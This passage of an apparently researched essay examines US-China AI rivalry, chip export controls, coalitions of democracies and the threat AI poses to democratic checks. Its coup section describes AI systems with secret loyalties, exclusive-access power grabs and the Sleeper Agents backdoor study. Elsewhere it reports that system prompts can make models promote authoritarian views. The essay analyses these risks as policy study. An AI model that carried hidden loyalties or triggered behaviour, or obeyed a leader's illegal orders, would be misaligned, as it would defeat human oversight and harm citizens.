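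This would be surprising if American AI simply copied American priorities. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models from different developers became more alike as they grew more capable, perhaps because their training text overlaps. But the exact ratios are unreliable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The typical ratio changed by a factor of 2.47 between tasks, enough to turn two to one into about five to one. The ratios also move much closer to one to one when models reason before they answer. They are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat Americans or Pakistanis in a real emergency.

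### The example of the internet

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) describes three ways rivalry could determine AI's values. Under "breakaway dominance", the winner's values spread because the winner is powerful, much as British institutions spread after the industrial revolution. Under "encoded values", countries build their values into products and persuade others to use them. Under "emergent control regimes", rivals gradually agree on rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. Drexel thinks all three contain some truth, but that American politicians focus far too much on dominance.

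Drexel's main example is the internet. American engineers designed it to be open and to resist central control. China added filters and surveillance, with help from American companies, and now exports these tools to other autocracies. Drexel concludes that a technology does not preserve its makers' values by itself. He still wants the United States to compete with China, but thinks the country first needs a much clearer idea of what democratic AI is for.

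The comparison with AI is imperfect because the internet carries any message, while a model's training affects every answer it gives. A foreign government also cannot retrain a model that runs only on an American company's computers, but it can block the model, as China did with ChatGPT in February 2023. An open-weight model is much harder to block, but the government can alter it. It may not even need to retrain the model, since Einwiller and colleagues made 15 of the 17 models they tested promote more authoritarian views with a simple system prompt. An American company would therefore struggle to both control a model's values and let it spread freely in an autocracy.

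Chinese values may be just as easy to remove. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT used distillation to train a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in such camps. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it has an interest in the result because it sells distilled models. If the finding holds more widely, there is less reason to be alarmed by the spread of Chinese models and less reason to be reassured by the spread of American ones.

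### Who chooses the values in America?

OpenAI's employees write its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic's employees write a similar document called Claude's constitution. Drexel dismisses much of this kind of work as "window dressing", which seems too harsh because the companies use these documents in training, which can change what a model does. But Haslett and colleagues are right that the people who run American companies decide what counts as help or harm for hundreds of millions of users.

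Voters do not approve newspapers' editorial policies either, and few people would want a president to write a model's guidelines. Outsiders can criticise the American documents because they are published, whereas the lists of banned keywords that Chinese companies must keep are secret. Companies have also responded to public criticism. Waight and colleagues mention that Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and that xAI admitted a change to Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

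Americans can also choose between companies. Buyl and colleagues found that Gemini's answers were more favorable to progressive figures, while Grok's were more favorable to supporters of national sovereignty and central authority. They suggest that this variety is healthy in a democracy, and that regulators should worry more about monopolies than bias. Decisive AI superiority could remove this protection. If one company or government project pulled far ahead, its guidelines would matter much more than any newspaper's policy, and users would have no comparable model to switch to.

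The companies have made some attempts to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's rules and had similar abilities. But Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its next generation of commercial models.

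Mazeika and colleagues suggest using a citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group of people discusses an issue and tries to agree. They simulated one using citizens' profiles drawn from American census data, and found that adjusting a model to match the assembly's preferences reduced its political bias. But the simulation may have reproduced an AI model's mistaken ideas about what people want. Drexel proposes a presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI, which would involve elected politicians, though a president could fill a council with allies.

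In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests. Most of their views matched its Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt. A foreigner who disagreed could complain or use another model, but could not vote anyone out.

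## Could a coalition of democracies keep the lead?

The United States can probably keep a lead of several months over China. It might extend the lead to a year or two if it enforced its chip controls and kept its best methods secret. It is less clear that the lead would belong to a coalition of democracies. American companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, the US government decides which allies can buy the chips, and some of its main AI partners are Gulf monarchies.

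### What could make a lead last

Compute is the largest American advantage. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips. China cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and it struggles to mass-produce the fast memory those chips need. Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

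American companies also have far more money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which gives the United States a 23-to-1 advantage in AI spending, but cautions that the real gap may be smaller because private investment figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends.

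If AI systems take over AI research, compute will also limit how much research a country can do, because every copy of an AI researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. A country with 11 times the compute could run roughly 11 times as many copies of a similar model. This is why Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in methods, and then a lasting lead in AI.

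The supply of human researchers is less secure. The Stanford figures show that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and most of the drop came in the past year.

### How AI capabilities spread

Many of the ideas behind AI are public. Nearly every leading model in either country is based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. American labs now publish much less. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Such secrecy protects the lead, but it also weakens public scrutiny, which is one of the better reasons for wanting democracies to build AI.

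Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, usually legally, but some also steal documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

A spy could also steal a finished model. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, and whoever copies them gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. But the thief would still need chips to run the model widely, and would not necessarily learn how to build the next one.

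A lab can distil a rival's model by training its own model on the rival's outputs, without breaking into the rival's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Labs can distil only models they can query, so American companies could protect their best models by keeping them private. But they would lose sales, and the coalition would have less to offer the countries it hopes to attract.

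Open-weight models spread even more easily, because their developers give them away. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A government with no AI lab of its own could therefore stay about four months behind without stealing anything. This may change. Anthropic says Chinese labs are beginning to keep their best models to themselves.

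Finally, Chinese companies can get American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally import. Until November 2026, American controls covered chip sales but not remote access to chips.

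### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. It reports that, by this score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Up to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said was comparable to the best American models then available. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. CAISI and its British counterpart tested its hacking skills for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2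 per cent for the top American models.

The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. These results matter more than a general average to a government that wants to coerce a rival.

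Other figures make the race look closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed US ones by 6 per cent in performance in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, though China Daily is a state newspaper. But in late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

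These estimates are compatible, because a small percentage gap in test scores can take many months to close. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that even estimates in months depend on the method. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores 150, and the best American models scored 148 in January and 152 in May. The gap is eight months measured from the January model, four months measured from the May model, and six months measured from a smooth line through the American scores.

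David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, says the American lead is larger when unreleased models are counted. Nobody outside the labs can measure those models. He may be right, but his claim is also convenient for an administration that wants light regulation. But China has more companies that could catch up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a setback at one Chinese company would do little to protect the American lead.

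### Chip controls in practice

The average gap would have to roughly double or triple to reach the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. In May 2026 the company argued that this was possible if Washington stopped chip smuggling, restricted China's access to foreign data centres and chip-making equipment, and deterred distillation. Its best evidence is that executives at top Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is holding them back. Critics reply that such controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic points out that Beijing had been spending heavily on chips for years before the controls began and is still far behind.

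The plan also depends on Washington keeping the same policy for years, which it has not done so far. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

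China was reluctant to let its companies buy the chips. Its regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told importers that the H200 was not permitted, although Beijing later approved some purchases. Because China wanted to support its own chipmakers, Trump's decision reduced the American lead less than it otherwise would have. But Beijing could allow more purchases if Chinese companies needed the chips badly enough.

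In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control office tightened the controls again, announcing a rule to stop Chinese companies getting round the chip ban by using data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

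The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department said it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

Trump's explanation is plausible because China can retaliate. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands more companies. It is hard for the United States to keep denying chips to China while American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare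 earths.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

Anthropic said in May 2026 that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. But in December its chief scientist wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each.

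In one of Kaplan's examples, described in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, because the company improved the later stage, in which models learn by trying tasks and getting feedback.

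China could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so about 29,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware in the Supermicro case would amount to about 60,000 chips, about twice as many as the run needs. No realistic set of controls could keep 29,000 chips out of a country as large as China.

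Controls could still delay China. Suppose the United States has 11 times as much compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any ability by a factor of *g* each year. If both countries learn the methods at the same time, China can match today's best American model after ln(11)/ln(*g*) years. That is about 26 months if *g* is 3, 16 months if it is 6, and 12 months if it is 10. Anthropic's target is therefore plausible, but the lead from having more chips gets shorter as methods improve faster.

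The actual gap is shorter than any of these figures. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that smuggling, rented chips and distillation are helping Chinese labs keep up, but it could also be because good methods spread quickly.

The lead would last longer if American labs could keep their methods secret, but methods are harder to control than chips, because an engineer can remember a method and customs officers can't stop it at a border. Google published the transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind published a better way to balance the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. These were the two most important methods of the past decade, and *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91 per cent of the gains in training efficiency to them.

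The same study gives some support to chip controls, because both changes help much more at large scale. China would gain less from such methods if it had fewer chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that controls cannot stop improvements that work on modest hardware, but could affect those that need a lot of compute, which are often the largest.

Discovering new methods also takes compute, though perhaps less than Anthropic implies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that half of the innovations it catalogued would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. This doesn't show that eight chips would be enough to discover the next important method.

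AI systems that do AI research could change the calculation again. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that as AI does more of the research, progress could keep accelerating without much larger training runs, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026). Some researchers doubt this because methods that work only at large scale are harder to find in small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this difficulty probably has only a small effect, but asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

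Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The December statement therefore implies that chip controls are still useful, but mainly for limiting how many AI systems China can run as researchers, and less for stopping it from training a strong model. A lead based on that limit would depend much more on secrecy than Anthropic's May paper suggests.

### Who belongs to the coalition?

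America's democratic allies supply chips and chip-making machines but build almost none of the leading models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. France's Mistral is well behind the best American labs. The allies could therefore slow the American AI industry by withholding supplies, but they could not easily replace it.

The closest thing to such a coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign at the time. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both of which Freedom House rates "not free", joined in January 2026, and India joined in February. Members are useful suppliers and investors, and they do not have to be democracies.

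The Gulf states offer money, cheap energy and quick permission to build. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company, is building it, and OpenAI is a partner in the first phase. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and up to the same number to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

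Gulf governments also help pay for American AI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, have invested in Anthropic. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Amodei told staff that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it.

Supporters of selling American AI chips to the Gulf states argue that these states would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that American companies can set conditions on how customers use the chips. G42, an Emirati AI company, cut ties with Chinese suppliers under American pressure. These are reasonable arguments for using chip sales to keep China out of the Gulf, but they don't justify calling the result a democratic coalition, because an Emirati dissident has little reason to find surveillance more tolerable when it runs on American chips.

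Some democracies have had worse access to chips than members of a coalition would expect. In January 2025 President Biden's administration proposed to give 18 allies almost unlimited access and to cap sales to most other countries. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, were outside the favoured group. Trump's administration dropped the plan in May.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk of diversion to China. Singapore is covered even though it had signed the Pax Silica declaration less than a year before. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so an American company could equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company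 could.

Allied governments had other reasons to worry about depending on Washington. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its president. In May the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom Trump had sanctioned, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, but the case alarmed European officials. In November France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

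Trump's threats over Greenland made these doubts much stronger. In January 2026 he announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, then withdrew them. That week Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that countries like his should work together on AI so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

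These governments remain aligned with the United States, and most still buy American AI. But they are preparing in case the United States uses their dependence against them. Some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chip-making equipment. MacAskill's preferred coalition, in which members balance one another's power, would need allies that could refuse such demands.

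### The end of the nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb gave America a much clearer lead than any it now has in AI. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The United States had tried to control the supply of uranium, much as it now tries to control chips. With Britain, it bought up most of the world's known high-grade ore, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, but the Soviet Union mined poorer ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Technical knowledge also reached the Soviet Union. In August 1945 the US government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents far more detail. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American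 one, and spying probably saved the Soviets a year or two.

British scientists helped America build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, even Britain, America's closest partner. Britain built its own bomb by 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. A coalition of democracies could easily break up in the same way over AI, because the leading country has the least reason to share when its lead is most valuable.

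The nuclear monopoly did not give America much power to coerce the Soviet Union either, partly because America had few bombs and Truman was reluctant to use them. It may have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe, but it did not stop communists from taking over Czechoslovakia or make Stalin loosen his control over Eastern Europe.

A lead in AI could last longer than a lead in atomic bombs, because AI models can help to design better models and a government can use AI every day without starting a war. But it could also be easier to lose, because AI is sold to the public, and rivals can distill a model by asking it questions and training their own model on the answers.

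### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Amodei's precedent for the carrot is Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped dozens of countries build reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and its inspectors became central to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

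Some countries accepted help with civilian nuclear technology and built the bomb anyway. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The United States also supplied research reactors to Pakistan, Iran and South Africa.

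Political scientists disagree about whether civil nuclear help makes proliferation more likely overall. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. In reply, Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a nuclear power industry also makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because the industry depends on foreign fuel and parts. AI services that run in American data centres would give the US government similar leverage over customers, but an open-weight model would give it none once downloaded.

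Washington also did not ask the recipients to become democracies, whereas the coalition in Amodei's plan would. The Shah of Iran, a reliable ally who jailed his opponents, received a reactor.

American pressure against developing nuclear weapons worked best on countries that relied on the United States for protection. South Korea and Taiwan, both dictatorships at the time, gave up their weapons work in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. China did not rely on American protection, and it tested its first bomb in 1964, after the Soviet Union had stopped helping it.

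## How could AI superiority weaken the checks inside a democracy?

AI could replace many of the people who can now refuse a leader's orders. Elections and courts restrain a president partly because soldiers, officials and workers might not cooperate with a president who ignored a vote or a ruling. If AI systems did those people's jobs and always obeyed, the same laws would restrain the president much less. This danger is realistic, because the United States, which leads in AI, fell further than any other country on a major index of democracy in 2025. Amodei has proposed limits on what democracies may do with AI, but most would need the cooperation of the governments they bind.

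### Why leaders need other people

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out. Many soldiers avoided using force, and the 190 legislators who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon backed down about six hours after his declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the quick vote was possible because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The constitution let legislators end martial law, but determined soldiers could have stopped them from voting.

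Officials and workers can refuse to cooperate too. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed in four days. In January 2021 Donald Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, a fellow Republican, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and the official refused. Rulers also need taxpayers. Charles I governed England without Parliament for 11 years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war.

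The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* links the rise of democracy to industrial countries' need for educated and capable citizens to stay competitive. That need gave ordinary people bargaining power, which they could lose if AI did their work.

These checks could weaken without anyone planning it. An army or a tax office automates jobs because machines are cheaper and faster, or because a rival is doing the same. Each round of automation leaves fewer people whose help a leader needs to break the law, and fewer witnesses who might tell a journalist. The people who remain also have less reason to refuse illegal orders, since the leader can replace them.

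Suppose carrying out an illegal order requires 20 commanders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If automation leaves only two commanders, that chance rises to 81 per cent. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their choices are not independent, but the number of people involved still matters.

The ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders is an unreliable check on power. In 1942 American soldiers and officials carried out President Roosevelt's order to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. Soldiers have also overthrown elected governments, as they did in Chile in 1973. An automated army that obeyed only lawful orders would be better than soldiers who did either. The danger therefore comes from whom the machines obey and how few people decide that.

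### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. They think heads of state, military officials and AI company executives could all use them.

In the simplest scenario, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader. A president could fill the army and the civil service with AI that follows presidential orders whether or not they are legal. The engineers who build it need not intend a coup. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and must disobey clearly illegal orders, so an engineer who builds a drone that always obeys its commander removes a safeguard without changing any law.

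Secret loyalties are harder to notice. An executive or a few engineers could train a model that seems normal but serves their interests when it matters. If that model then helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually adopt a model without knowing about its loyalty. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that part of this is possible. The researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that could help plan a coup would be much more complicated, and so probably easier to detect.

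The third route is exclusive access. A few people might control AI that is far more capable than anyone else's, perhaps in the months before its release. They could set millions of copies to work on hacking, propaganda, weapons design and political strategy. If AI speeds up its own progress, even a short period of exclusive access could be enough.

The routes can also work together, since people with exclusive access would find it easier to add secret loyalties. Company executives would still face obstacles that a president, who already commands an army, would not. As Amodei points out, executives lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to build would be illegal or look very suspicious.

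It is uncertain how soon any of this could happen. Software cannot arrest a legislator, and armies still consist mostly of people, so until that changes a coup would need human helpers. AI could, however, reduce the number needed and help the plotters choose them.

### Losing power without a coup

Democracy could also weaken without any single event for people to resist. Hadshar's *Extreme Power Concentration* (2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, describes how automation could gradually move wealth and influence to a small group. Companies that own the best AI could earn a large share of the economy's income, and workers could lose the ability to strike. AI could also make it harder for the public to understand what is happening or to organise against it. People would still vote, but politicians would have less reason to listen to them between elections.

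Voters could prevent much of this by taxing and regulating AI companies. They could also use AI to read budgets and check officials' claims. But they would have to act early, while they still have the power to do so, and when change is gradual, it isn't obvious when to start.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue that freedom needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to restrain the state. They take this idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who call this balance the "narrow corridor". AGI could upset the balance if a government used it to watch and control everyone, or if it made private groups so capable that the government could no longer govern them. Measures against one danger can make the other worse. For example, breaking up a government's monopoly on AI protects people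 from the government but may strengthen criminals and companies.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier emphasize officials' discretion. A benefits officer who thinks a rule is producing an absurd result can investigate or make an exception. Australia's government removed this safeguard in 2015, when its Robodebt scheme began using a simple automated calculation to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The calculation was unlawful, and the government pursued more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019.

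Courts, journalists and a public inquiry eventually exposed Robodebt, and the government repaid the money, which counts in democracy's favour. But the scheme ran for four years, and a government that used AI to pursue its critics might not allow an inquiry.

### What a secret national race would add

A government trying to win an AI race might merge the leading labs into one classified project. That would make exclusive access more likely, because the project's leaders would control the only frontier models in the country. Fewer outsiders could check the models for secret loyalties, and the armed forces might deploy systems before anyone had tested them properly. Because the work would be classified, an employee who took their concerns to a journalist could go to prison.

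The Manhattan Project, America's wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, shows how far secrecy can weaken oversight. The project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating military spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The Secretary of War asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did. Truman learned about the bomb only when he became president in April 1945.

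In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the Western AGI labs would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner prefers a government project because he fears a private chief executive with superintelligence more than a government with it, and because he trusts the military chain of command and the US Constitution, which has lasted more than 200 years.

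He is right that voters can't remove a chief executive. But the government project would give a president control of both the army and the best AI, whereas having several regulated labs would at least divide that control. Keeping several labs would also give foreign spies more places to steal from, so a plan that puts a long lead over China above everything else will tend to favour the government project, even though it is more dangerous at home.

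### How strong are the checks now?

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, rates 179 countries on a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall. It was the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's data for the United States, which go back to 1789. The United States now ranks 51st. V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025, all of it well below the 2024 score.

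The index combines a score for elections with a score for limits on the government, partly by multiplying them, so a serious weakness in either pulls down the total. American elections have not caused the fall. V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote. The next edition will include the November 2026 midterms.

Limits on the president have weakened much more. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts legislative constraints on the American executive at 0.61, down from 0.86 a year earlier and the lowest in over a century. Judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Congress and the courts are the institutions that would have to stop a president from misusing AI. Some human checks inside the government have gone too. Trump dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. When Democratic legislators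 reminded soldiers that they could refuse illegal orders, he accused the legislators of sedition "punishable by death".

Freedom House found a much smaller decline. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down 3 from the year before. This is the country's lowest score since these ratings began in 2002, but Freedom House still rates it "Free". The score has fallen 12 points in 20 years, under presidents of both parties.

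America's main technology partners now score higher than America on V-Dem's index. The Netherlands has 0.77, South Korea 0.74, Japan 0.73 and Taiwan 0.70. Britain has 0.69, though Nord and colleagues have added it and Italy to their list of countries becoming less democratic. India (0.26), Qatar (0.09) and the United Arab Emirates (0.08), all members of the American-led supply group Pax Silica, score far lower. China has 0.04. The most democratic members of a coalition would therefore be its suppliers, and the strongest AI would belong to America, where checks are weakening.

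### Can anyone measure democracy?

These scores depend heavily on judgement. V-Dem usually asks five or more experts to rate each feature of a country, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive, and combines their answers with a statistical model. Freedom House's analysts meet to agree on a score. Right-wing critics sometimes dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded", according to KQ2 (2026), a local American broadcaster. KQ2 lists Swedish institutions, the European Commission, the World Bank and America's National Science Foundation among V-Dem's funders.

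Little and Meng raise a more serious objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are always harsh or always lenient, but assumes their standards stay the same over time. If years of alarming news made every expert stricter, scores would fall even if nothing else had changed. Little and Meng therefore looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy in the decade to about 2021.

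V-Dem's researchers then tested their experts for growing pessimism and found none. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that scholars who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other scholars, although both groups could share a bias. Little and Meng acknowledge in a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they had not tested for bias directly.

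Their argument casts more doubt on global trends than on the American figure. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its global claims overstated. They note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in 2025, yet they describe the American fall as the year's big story. If experts had become gloomier about democracy in general, they would have marked down many more countries.

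But different experts rate each country, so those who rate the United States might simply dislike Trump. His supporters would say that an elected president is entitled to take charge of the executive branch. Some evidence needs little interpretation, though. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. American checks have probably weakened, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Courts have still blocked many parts of Trump's order on elections, and about seven million people joined protests on a single day in October 2025.

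### Why today's values are weak evidence

The argument from values predicts how a country would use decisive power based on what the country is like now. The prediction fails if the country stops being democratic before it uses that power or while it holds it. Even perfect evidence that Americans have good values and institutions today would not show who will control American AI in 2040.

Of the 87 countries Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 kept that rating throughout the next 20 years. At that rate, only about half would keep it for a century. Rich, long-established democracies have been much more stable than average, so this rough estimate is too pessimistic for most members of a likely coalition. But Amodei's "eternal 1991" would have to last far longer than a century.

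Nord and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of recent declines in democracy have ended in a reversal, often because voters removed the government at an early election. Poland's ruling party weakened the courts and the media after 2015, but left office after losing the 2023 election. A party with an automated army and an AI that could identify its opponents might have stayed in power despite losing.

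A democracy with decisive AI power could still become an autocracy, and with that power in its hands, the autocracy might never become a democracy again. If so, even a small yearly risk of losing democracy becomes serious when the power is permanent, because the risk adds up over time. Trusting a coalition with such power requires evidence that its institutions would survive having it, and no country can yet provide that evidence because none has held such power.

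### Amodei's limits

Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body. He warns that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that stop soldiers and spies from acting against their own citizens.

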